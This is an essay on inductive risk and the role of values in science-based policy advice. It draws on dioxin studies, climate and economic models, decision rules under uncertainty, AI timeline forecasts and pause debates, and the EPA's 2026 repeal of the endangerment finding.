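Douglas showed that inductive risk arises long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while treating them as healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. One industry-sponsored re-evaluation made dioxin look less potent and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

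Douglas thinks scientists should weigh these consequences, as everyone else must when a mistake could hurt people. She allows values an indirect role, in deciding how much evidence a claim needs, but not a direct role, in which the wish for a conclusion takes the place of evidence for it. This distinction depends on how a value functions in the reasoning, not on what kind of value it is (Douglas 2009). A scientist who fears dioxin may therefore demand strong evidence before calling it safe, but may not record a clearly healthy liver as cancerous to get dioxin banned.

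*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier 2021) describes a study that appears to break this rule. Gilles-Éric Séralini, a longtime campaigner against genetically modified crops, fed rats modified maize for two years and reported more cancer. He used a strain of rat that tends to get cancer anyway, in groups a fifth of the standard size. Carrier concludes that the design would have indicated harm even if the maize was harmless.

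Douglas's rule excludes that, but it is hard to enforce in less obvious cases. Two pathologists might mark the same doubtful slide as cancerous, one because she thinks missing a poison is the worse error and the other because he wants a ban, and their published counts would be identical. Lewens argues in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* that the rule may also exclude too much, since good ethical argument has its own standards and is not just wishful thinking. That is a fair point about partly evaluative claims, such as the claim that a policy has improved people's well-being, but it doesn't apply to a count of rats with tumours.

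### Hedged findings and the duty to give a judgement

Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid making these choices for other people. In *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013), he says the argument from inductive risk assumes that policy advice requires unhedged statements, such as "dioxin causes cancer". Scientists can instead count the doubtful slides both ways, run several models, and report the resulting range, or say what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. In his view, elected institutions should choose a society's goals, and they cannot do so if experts have already built their own goals into the findings.

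Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that dismissing this possibility as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks any remaining doubt is like doubting that the external world exists.

A claim this weak may no longer help anyone choose. Suppose scientists are practically certain that the sea at a port will rise by between 20 centimetres and two metres. If even 20 centimetres would flood the town, the council knows it needs a wall, but it cannot work out from the range whether to build for one metre or two. Scientists who offer a narrower range are more likely to be wrong, so they have to decide how much risk of error to accept for a more useful answer, which is the question Rudner raised.

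*Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022) objects that hedging can violate a "no-passing-the-buck" principle, under which scientists ought to give their judgement when they can and when public policy needs it. Betz's partial reply is that a hedged finding is still an expert judgement and much more useful than raw data. He agrees that scientists would have a reason not to give value-free advice if it proved harmful, but he thinks critics have offered little evidence of harm.

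Stamenkovic's proposal would ease some of the pressure on scientists to make value judgements by separating the claims that science accepts from the claims that people act on. A mayor can evacuate a town because of a 30% chance of flooding without any scientist having to declare that the flood will come. Carrier doubts that practically certain findings could ever determine the right mix of emission cuts, adaptation and engineering. He wants advisers to state social goals openly as premises, without endorsing them, and to prepare several policy packages for different goals.

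### Priorities that shape a model

Parker and Winsberg argue that values can affect a probability even if scientists do everything Jeffrey asked. Ideally, a scientist would calculate the probability of a hypothesis H from new evidence e and all her background knowledge B, written p(H | e & B). For a complex system such as the climate this is too difficult, so she calculates p(H | e & B′), where B′ leaves out some of what she knows and replaces some of the rest with a computer model. Every such model contains simplifications, and its builders tolerated some rather than others partly because of what they most wanted to predict, and hence because of what they or their funders cared about. With other priorities they would have built a different model, and the same evidence would have produced a different probability.

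Their main climate example is the UK's official 2009 projections. Scientists ran a climate model with many settings for its uncertain parameters and gave more weight to settings that better matched past observations. They also allowed for the error that would remain even with the best settings.

Suppose that one setting of the model matches past temperatures best and gives a region a 10% chance of severe drought, while another matches past rainfall best and gives it a 40% chance. If scientists care most about temperature and give the first setting 80% of the weight and the second 20%, the chance of drought is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If they care most about rainfall and reverse the weights, it is 34%. A farmer who should dig a well if the chance is above 25% would dig it only in the second case, even though the scientists know the same things in both.

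Correcting for this influence is often impossible in practice. Teams develop large models in layers over many years. If an early team represented clouds crudely, a later team may have represented another process in a way that happens to cancel the error. Representing clouds more accurately could then make the whole model worse. Nobody knows how these errors interact, so nobody can work out what probability the model would have given if the teams had had other priorities. Agreement between models is little reassurance if their builders had similar priorities. Asking experts for their own probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because they developed their intuitions by working with the models.

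Carrier rejects Winsberg's earlier and stronger version of this argument, replying that people can often find the values in a model and separate them from the facts. He mentions that Nordhaus turned his disputed discount rate into an adjustable setting and labelled one choice "Stern-discounting". This separation works for a single labelled number in an economic model, but it is much less plausible for thousands of old modelling decisions about clouds and oceans.

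Parker and Winsberg do not think this influence makes scientists find what they hope to find. If a German weather agency prioritizes predicting rain in Germany, that doesn't push its forecast for Hamburg towards rain or sunshine. The influence can still be unfair. African countries that rely on global forecasts from Europe and North America may get worse predictions of rain because the models' builders did not prioritize African rainfall. Similarly, if an ecosystem model lumps several species together, it cannot show what a policy would do to the one species that a community depends on for food.

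### How economists should advise on catastrophe

In integrated assessment models, modelling choices can point more clearly towards a policy. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks how economists who advise governments should represent a small and uncertain chance of climate catastrophe. He starts from Martin Weitzman's work on severe warming. Weitzman and a coauthor put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at about 3% if greenhouse gases stabilise at 550 parts per million, and at 11% if they stabilise at 700.

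Weitzman argued that combining this uncertainty with uncertainty about the damage produces a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of an extreme loss shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the loss grows. He proved that in a simplified case this makes the expected loss infinite. Roughly, if each worse disaster is half as likely as the last but twice as harmful, each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit.

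A government can't spend an infinite amount, so the economist has to cap the loss, for example by putting a finite value on civilisation. This cap is a value judgement, and the model's result can depend heavily on it. Simon Dietz instead assumed that the world could lose at most 99% of its consumption. His average estimates of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide ran from $224 to $445. With the same underlying model, a US government working group had estimated about $43 in one comparable scenario, though part of the difference comes from the group's higher discount rate.

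Frank thinks advisers have duties to be honest about uncertainty and to consider what happens if they are wrong. Suppose the evidence permits both a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one, so that honesty doesn't settle which to use. If an economist wrongly uses the fat-tailed model, society spends too much on cutting emissions. If she wrongly uses the thin-tailed one, society may fail to prevent the collapse of civilisation. The second mistake is far worse, so she should use the fat-tailed model.

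Frank admits that the argument is weakest where it treats models as either permissible or impermissible, with nothing in between. The evidence might permit both models and still favour the thin-tailed one, and he has no rule for how much accuracy to give up for caution. He also has no argument that using the fat-tailed model alone is better than averaging it with others.

Caution can also be counted twice. Suppose an economist believes that the chance of collapse is 1% but reports 2% to be safe, and a minister who doesn't know this doubles every catastrophic risk as a safety margin. The minister will act as if the chance were 4%, which is more cautious than either intended. Publishing both models with an explanation would avoid this. Frank would reply that advisers cannot do the same for every uncertain choice in a large model without overwhelming the minister with numbers. That is true of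 fifty choices, but an adviser can surely explain the two or three that change the answer most.

### What trust in a model brings with it

Rudner's argument gives some support to the view that trusting a model's reliability commits one to its policy conclusions. People who say that a model is, or isn't, reliable enough to act on have weighed one error against another, and others can ask them to defend how they did so.

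Suppose a minister refuses to restrict AI development until scientists are 99% sure that it is dangerous. Assuming the restrictions would work, that threshold makes sense only if imposing them needlessly would be 99 times as bad as the disaster they would prevent. The minister probably doesn't believe that. She may have applied the standard of proof for a scientific textbook to a precaution, a confusion that Stamenkovic's distinction prevents.

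But this argument commits the minister to her own values, not the modeller's. How far people take on a modeller's values depends on which claims they trust. Someone who relies on an agency's verdict that a drug is unsafe also relies on the agency's view of which errors are worse, but someone who relies only on its finding that the drug has an 80% chance of being safe does not. A dying patient can believe everything in the agency's laboratory reports and still want a drug it has rejected.

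A forecaster's undisclosed caution can occasionally decide a policy. Suppose the evidence allows any figure from 35% to 50% for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a forecaster publishes 50% because she considers complacency a worse mistake than alarm. A government that would require outside audits at any chance above 5% will require them whichever figure in that range she publishes. But if it would impose a pause only above 45%, her caution decides whether it does. Her values matter here because the 45% threshold falls within the range the evidence allows, which the government could have found out by asking for the whole range.

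AI forecasters also can't follow Frank's advice as easily as climate economists can. An excessive carbon tax would be far less harmful than the collapse of civilisation, so it is fairly clear which error climate economists should take more care to avoid. People disagree about which error is worse in AI. Ruth thinks it is worse to expect AI too late and be unprepared, while Tomas thinks it is worse to raise a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary pause. If forecasters favour early dates for safety's sake, they are adopting Ruth's judgement, and Tomas can adjust for that without distrusting their evidence.

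The choice of milestone also reflects somebody's interests. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is a sensible milestone for studying when AI will speed up its own development. A labour ministry might care more about when AI will replace half of all clerical workers, which the project's model doesn't predict. Someone can accept the forecast without thinking that the Automated Coder date matters more, even though that is the date people debate.

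Choosing which harms to model can affect policy much more than choosing a cautious probability. In Bostrom's basic model, launching superintelligence either kills everyone or succeeds. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by six, because it would drive research into secret military projects. If we count only extinction, the pause is better. But someone who accepts every probability in the model and thinks such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should oppose the pause, since the added harm is equivalent to three points of extinction risk and the benefit is only two. Dictatorship's absence from the model is no evidence that it is unlikely or unimportant, though readers can easily take it that way when only extinction has a number.

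### Assessing without recommending

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) aims to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its reports describe what different emissions paths would do to the climate and what it would take to follow them, and leave the choice to governments. Betz presents the panel as proof that careful hedging can work. Its authors express many findings with a fixed scale of terms, in which "likely", for example, means a probability above 66%. Parker and Winsberg compare the share of model projections that exceeded 2°C of warming by 2100 with the panel's verdicts:

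| Emissions scenario | Projections above 2°C | IPCC judgement of warming above 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (RCP2.6) | 22% | unlikely (below 33%) |
| RCP4.5 | 79% | more likely than not (above 50%) |
| RCP6.0 | 100% | likely (above 66%) |
| Highest (RCP8.5) | 100% | likely (above 66%) |

The panel clearly did not treat the share of models as a probability. The coarse scale also limits the influence of the modellers' priorities, because a small change in the projections would usually not change the verdict. Parker and Winsberg expect the panel would still have said "likely" if only 96% of the projections for RCP6.0 had exceeded 2°C.

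But a fixed scale creates a new choice, because a scientist who puts a probability between 60% and 70% must either say "likely" and risk overstating it or say "more likely than not" and risk understating it. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgements when they must put their results into a form policymakers require. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* likewise replies to Betz that the IPCC still has to translate its claims.

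The panel must also decide which evidence to admit. Carrier notes that any standard for this trades the risk of accepting false claims against the risk of discarding true ones. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of this century, and said these figures left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to quantify. The IPCC was honest about the omission, but a planner who remembered only the range would have built too low if the ice sheets turned out to matter.

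Declining to recommend anything can also have a practical effect. In 2001 the German Radiation Protection Commission considered the possible dangers of long-term mobile phone use, looking only for known causal processes and epidemiological results. It refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution because it considered that a political decision. Carrier calls the refusal politically barren. The refusal also left the existing limits in place, and the public could easily have taken it as approval of them.

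Under a rule similar to the IPCC's, the International AI Safety Report assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well technical safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma": acting early on limited evidence may lead governments to adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprotected. These are Rudner's two errors, and the report leaves governments to weigh them, which is broadly in line with Jeffrey's view.

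AI researchers have no equivalent of the climate model runs that compare emissions paths, so the AI report can't give governments nearly as much information as the IPCC can about what each policy would cause. Its authors also have to choose which risks to cover, and limiting the report to general-purpose AI leaves out harms from more specialised systems. The IPCC and the AI report's authors could both follow Carrier's suggestion and stay neutral by setting out which measures would suit a government that mainly wants to avoid extinction, and which would suit one that gives more weight to growth or to people now alive.

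## Choosing a policy when the model may be wrong

Even if a model supports a policy, there may be good reasons for the policy that have nothing to do with the model. People often overlook this and assume that if trusting a model would commit them to its policy, distrusting the model frees them from it. Suppose a minister stops believing a model that put the chance of a flood at 90%. She is back to whatever estimate she had before she saw the model, and she hasn't learned that the town is safe. If that estimate was 30%, a sea wall that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is still worth building.

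Because she distrusts the model, she need not accept policies that only a high probability could justify, such as moving the whole town inland. But she may also have no probability she is willing to defend, in which case she needs another way to choose.

### What the evidence leaves open

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes what to do when data and credible assumptions narrow an answer only to a range, which economists call partial identification. Suppose a regulator asks 100 AI companies whether they had a serious accident last year. Eighty answer, and 16 of those say yes. If none of the other 20 had an accident, the true rate is 16%, and if all of them did, it is 36%. The range is as wide as the share of companies that didn't answer, so asking 10,000 companies wouldn't narrow it if a fifth still didn't answer.

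Researchers commonly get a single figure by assuming that the missing answers resemble the ones they have, which here gives 20%. But a company that had an accident may be less likely to answer. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is.

The same reasoning applies to policies, because nobody can observe how people would have fared under a policy they didn't get. Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 1. Without further assumptions, the average outcome if everyone got a policy could lie anywhere in a range as wide as the share of people who didn't get it. Nobody has tried an industry-wide AI pause, so that share is 100% and the range runs from 0 to 1. Any belief about how a pause would turn out therefore depends on assumptions that connect it to things people have observed, such as how companies responded to earlier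 restrictions.

Credible assumptions can greatly reduce uncertainty. Manski imagines three doctors whose records put the survival rate for a treatment at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients would all respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out would not change the result.

Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude." Rival experts sometimes make exact but contradictory predictions because they started from different assumptions, and advocates sometimes pick the assumptions that produce the conclusion they want. He blames incentives, since scientists gain from striking findings and the public prefers simple analyses with a clear recommendation.

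Climate researchers face a version of this problem, because several dozen groups run different models and have no agreed way to rank them. They usually average the results, partly because they think policymakers want one projection. Averages tend to look accurate, but this may be only a result of how errors are calculated. If one model predicts 2°C of warming, another predicts 4°C and the truth is 4°C, their squared errors are 4 and 0, which average 2. The average prediction of 3°C has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the models' average error but higher than the second model's. Manski and two colleagues instead proposed treating every credible model as possibly right and looking for a policy that does reasonably well whichever model is right. Someone must still decide which models are credible, and Manski accepts that credibility is subjective.

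### Three rules for one choice

Suppose a government must either slow AI development or let it continue, and two models fit the evidence equally well. Slowing it leads to a loss of 60 whichever model is right. Letting it continue leads to no loss if model A is right and a loss of 100 if model B is right.

| | Cost if A is right | Cost if B is right | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
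| Slow | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 100 | 40 |

A government that wants to minimise its worst-case cost should slow, because slowing costs 60 at most and continuing could cost 100. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. If A is right, slowing has a regret of 60. If B is right, continuing has a regret of 40, because it costs 100 and slowing would have cost 60. A government that minimises its worst regret should therefore continue. One that minimises expected cost should slow only if it gives B a probability above 0.6.

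Someone certain of either model would get the same answer from all three rules. The rules can give different answers only when there is doubt about the models, so the choice of rule is a separate premise that doesn't follow from a model's reliability. Two ministers with the same doubts about A and B can therefore choose opposite policies without either making a mistake in logic.

All three rules have drawbacks. If continuing would cost 61 under model B instead of 100, a government following the worst-case rule would still slow, paying 60 for certain to avoid a possible extra cost of 1. Minimising regret can make the choice depend on an option nobody takes. Suppose the government could also choose a crash programme of defences that would cost 90 if model A is right and 10 if model B is right. The worst regret of continuing is now 90, because the programme would have cost only 10 under model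 B. The programme's worst regret is also 90, while that of slowing is still 60. Under this rule the government should now slow rather than continue, although the only change is a new option that it rejects. The expected-cost rule avoids both problems but requires a probability, and it gives no answer to a minister who can defend only a range of 40–80% for model B.

Manski concludes that a choice made this way can be reasonable but not optimal. But all the rules exclude any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. If outside audits gave the same protection as slowing, at a cost of 50 in either case, nobody should slow.

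When a government can treat parts of a population differently, it can minimise regret by mixing policies. Slowing 40% of the activity and letting the rest continue would lead to a loss of 24 if A is right and 84 if B is right, a regret of 24 either way. A mixture makes sense for medical treatments that affect only the patients who receive them, but it doesn't work for AI if one company left free to continue could build the dangerous system.

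*Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) criticizes the common habit of estimating a model's parameters and then doing whatever would be best if the estimates were exact. Manski recommends judging this habit by how it performs in every situation the decision maker considers possible, including ones the model leaves out. A government that always follows model A loses nothing if A is right, but the evaluation must also count the 100 it would lose if model B is right.

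### Weitzman and Nordhaus on catastrophic tails

Doubting a model can strengthen the case for the policy it supports. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. If warming is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, the average is still 3°C, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 units.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took this idea much further. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.2°C. Feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground, raise the figure to

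1.2 / (1 − g)

where g is their combined strength. At g = 0.6 the warming is 3°C, the usual best estimate. Weitzman added 0.067 to g to allow for greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils. This raises an estimate of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises 10°C to 22.6°C, because g is then close to 1. Starting from 22 published studies, he put the chance that a doubling would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming at about 5%, and more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

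Weitzman argues on theoretical grounds that no one can have more than crude figures. People can learn about the middle of a distribution from experience, but extreme events happen too rarely for them to learn how often to expect them. Someone who sees ordinary variation for a few decades can estimate its size but can't rule out that it is much larger. Averaging over those possibilities gives a distribution with a fat tail, even if the underlying variation is thin-tailed. His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is then infinite, because the dollar would be worth so much to people facing ruin.

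Capping the loss makes the answer finite, but the answer may then depend mostly on the cap, which Frank called a value judgement. Weitzman thought this problem could matter more to climate policy than the discount rate.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, spelled them out. Suppose the probability density of consumption c shrinks like cᵏ near zero, and an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to people with consumption c. The expected value of the dollar adds up terms of the form c^(k−η), and near zero their total is finite only if

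η < k + 1

Nordhaus estimated k from large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. These falls mostly came from causes such as wars and swings in commodity prices. With k at about 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, twice the value he uses.

Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, because it implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit. The theorem also does not include policies. If nothing people do could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are equally bad under every policy and do not affect which policy is best. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the tail outweighs everything else, though he agreed that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

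Weitzman had already answered the first version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models, so if it gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models are fragile too. He added that the gradual emission cuts that standard analyses recommend would let greenhouse gases reach about two and a half times their highest level in the past 800,000 years.

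Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested three climate-economy models and found that two do not support the dismal theorem, while the third does at low discount rates. According to Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, there is little or no evidence on how economies perform after 7°C of warming, so nobody has established whether the distribution of consumption has a fat or thin tail. Nordhaus's record of past disasters doesn't fill that gap, because none of them happened after that much warming.

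Nordhaus is right that an infinite expected loss can't by itself select a policy. But Weitzman's less dramatic point still holds. If a model recommends modest action because it gives almost no weight to extreme warming, people who distrust its assumptions about extreme warming have less reason to accept that recommendation.

### The case for precaution and the case against

Taking precautions means acting against a serious danger before anyone has established that it is real. The best argument for doing so is that some mistakes can't be corrected. A government that slows AI unnecessarily can let it speed up again, but no one could undo human extinction. Better evidence can also come too late. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, so governments that wait for obvious damage before cutting emissions will face more damage even after they cut them.

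The usual objection is that precautions have dangers of their own. Weitzman described his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and then asked whether it would freeze all progress if people took it literally. He also asked how to compare the bad tail of climate change with the bad tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. An AI pause also has a bad tail if it might push research into secret military projects or delay a cure for a future pandemic. A rule against any action that might end in catastrophe would then forbid both continuing AI development and pausing it.

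A delay is not fully reversible either. On Tomas's assumptions, a ten-year pause results in the deaths of hundreds of millions of people whom superintelligence might have saved. Weitzman noted a similar problem in climate policy, where a build-up of greenhouse gases and a huge investment in clean technology are both hard to undo if they turn out to be mistakes.

He therefore wanted to apply the principle case by case, depending on how much people know about the extremes. He worried less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which gives some reason to expect that artificial genes won't spread in the wild. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but he thought nobody had comparable grounds for setting an upper limit on how far the planet could warm. In 2009 he listed "runaway computer systems" among about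 half a dozen other possible catastrophes. He felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. By his own test, superintelligence now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of past cases.

Precaution is most persuasive when protection requires little sacrifice or when one side's worst case is clearly worse than the other's. Extinction is worse than a wasted decade on almost any welfare function. It is harder to know whether a pause makes extinction less likely, and a cautious person could fear being wrong either way.

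### Planning for a wide range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to AI timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks people should adopt a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines, because informed experts disagree widely and anyone who settles on a few years has to assume that nearly all of the others are wrong. By transformative AI, he means roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

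Ord points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had a broad distribution at the time. It implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo's forecasts have since moved earlier, so these figures are out of date, but the shift also shows how unwise it would have been to plan around his old median.

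Ord warns against using uncertainty as a reason to pick a favourite date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts say it might not. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, since it probably won't until the changes have begun.

Ord advises preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least ready then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be overdoing this and neglecting projects that take years to pay off. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. For someone who puts that chance at 60%, the book keeps only 40% of that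 value, so it would have to be at least two and a half times as valuable as a quick project to be worth writing. That person can still use Ord's method, but it gives much less support to slow projects.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the danger has clearly been too high and too close for at least two years, so people should stop refining forecast dates and work on solutions. In her view, a plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be good, but a pause until frontier AI is safe makes sense across a wide range of dates.

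An indefinite pause is less sensitive to the date than a temporary one. If a system would otherwise arrive in 2045, a two-year pause that begins now might end long before then, whereas a pause that lasts until developers can show that their systems are safe would still be in force. But a policy that is robust to the date can still depend on other doubtful claims. Elmore's argument depends on the danger being large and the pause reducing it, and anyone who doubts either claim has no reason to support the pause, whatever the date. The losses from an indefinite pause also grow the longer it lasts, so how long the safety work will take matters even if the arrival date doesn't.

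### Whether to act on a flawed forecast

titotal criticized the *AI 2027* model for technical faults that its makers partly conceded, but he objected most to people basing life decisions on what he considered a shoddy toy model. He advised them to look for plans robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could backfire if they are badly wrong.

*The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply on the same forum, accepts most of the technical criticism but not this conclusion. It repeats the forecasters' own point that doing nothing is also a bet, and adds that most people have made no preparations at all, so titotal's warning seems aimed at the wrong group. The reply lists what people had actually done in response to such forecasts, such as moving into AI safety work, saving more or postponing a PhD. These look like reasonable hedges, and few would do permanent damage if AI took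 decades. (Postponing children, also on the list, is harder to reverse.)

The reply's more interesting argument is that a robust plan may not exist. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might go into state politics now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Suppose each plan is worth 10 if its timeline is right and nothing otherwise, and a compromise is worth 3 either way. At even odds, committing to one plan is worth 5 on average, more than the compromise. Rough evidence that short timelines have a 60% chance instead of 40% changes which plan is best, so even a flawed model can be useful. But the compromise is the best choice for someone who wants to maximize the worst outcome, or to minimize how far they could fall short of the best plan (7 at most, against 10). titotal's advice fits those two rules, while the reply's fits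 maximizing expected value, so they would still partly disagree even if they agreed about the model.

In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise complained that titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, even though "you don't get to punt the decisions". He is right that people have to decide, but it doesn't follow that they should use whichever model exists. A bad model can be worse than none if its precision leads people to trust it more than they should. *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, helped politicians justify spending cuts in Europe, and became much less convincing after other economists corrected an error in its spreadsheet. A flawed forecast is a good reason to change plans when it adds to what someone already had grounds to believe, but a poor one when the decision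 depends on the part of the model that critics have shown to be arbitrary.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from theory. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither similar past events nor an established theory, so they rely on personal judgement, which nobody can test on an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

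Their criticism of the numbers is largely right, but an unreliable probability can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 10,000 units and the evidence can't exclude any probability from 1% to 10%. Audits that cost 5 units and remove a tenth of the risk would have an expected benefit of 10 to 100, so they are worthwhile at any of these probabilities. A pause that costs 300 and removes half the risk would have an expected benefit of 50 to 500, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 6%, which the evidence can't settle.

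Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible would rule out those audits too, unless they had other benefits. That protects governments from exaggerated forecasts, but it gives the risk of extinction no weight in the decision, even when it should have some on every defensible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that measures such as better computer security often do have other benefits, and governments can start with those. A government that also refuses a pause until someone produces a reliable probability is in a similar position to Ord's mayor. In the example, it is behaving as if the chance of extinction were below 6%, with no better evidence for that than its opponents have for a higher figure.

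## Laws and company rules that fix the response in advance

A government that waits for a reliable probability before it acts can always ask for a more reliable one. One way to prevent this is to settle the response before the evidence arrives. A legislature can pass a law requiring officials who reach a certain finding to take a certain action, and a company can make a similar promise about its own products. The law or promise supplies the bridge premise that connects the finding to the action. An official who accepts the finding is committed to the action even if she would have weighed the consequences differently, because someone with authority has already weighed them. She may still think the law foolish and vote to change it, since it binds her only as an official.

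### The Clean Air Act's trigger

Section 202(a)(1) of the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate emissions from new vehicles if those emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA's Ability to Fight Climate Change* reports that the Act counts effects on weather and climate as effects on welfare. Section 202(a)(1) does not make the duty to regulate conditional on whether regulation would be worth its cost.

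In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It doubted that it had the authority, and said that regulating would be unwise even if it did, partly because this might weaken the president's position in climate talks with developing countries. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that foreign policy has no bearing on whether they endanger anyone. The Court left that finding to the EPA, which could decline to regulate if it found no danger, or if it had a reasonable explanation, grounded in the Act, for not deciding. Scientific uncertainty could justify not deciding only if it was too profound for a reasoned judgement.

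In its 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations, and that vehicles contribute to the threat. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

The finding itself required judgement, because the Act doesn't specify how likely or how bad a harm must be. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, the same appeals court had held that danger depends on probability and severity together, so a small chance of a great harm can qualify. On that view, a 5% chance of losing 100 lives may be as much of a danger as a 50% chance of losing ten. The EPA still has to decide how large the combined risk must be, which is Rudner's question about how much evidence is enough.

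Accepting the finding committed an administration to regulating vehicles, but still left it a wide choice of regulations. The finding didn't determine how strict the standard should be, and the Act required the EPA to consider the cost of compliance and the time manufacturers would need. President Obama's rules called for cuts in new cars' emissions of roughly 5% a year. The first Trump administration replaced them with rules that called for about 1.5% a year, under the same endangerment finding.

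### Repealing the rule instead of disputing the science

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. President Trump called the finding "a giant scam", and the EPA's 2025 proposal had relied partly on a report by five climate contrarians. But *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that the agency's final justification relied far more on law than on rejecting climate science. Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* also states that the final rule does not depend on any new findings about the climate.

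The EPA's main argument is that Section 202(a) never authorised it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Someone can accept every projection behind the 2009 finding and still agree, because the dispute is over what Congress told the EPA to do, which is the bridge premise linking the projections to the standards.

The EPA also argues that the standards are futile because eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material impact on global climate indicators through 2100. A person can also accept this claim about the policy's effect while trusting the climate models. But whether an impact is "material" depends on what it is worth. Suppose warming will do $20 trillion of damage and ending these emissions would prevent half a percent of it. The effect would hardly show on a graph of global temperature, but it would be worth $100 billion. If every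 source that small were exempt, sources that together caused all the warming could each escape regulation. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that environmental groups also object that the EPA relied on modelling the public never saw.

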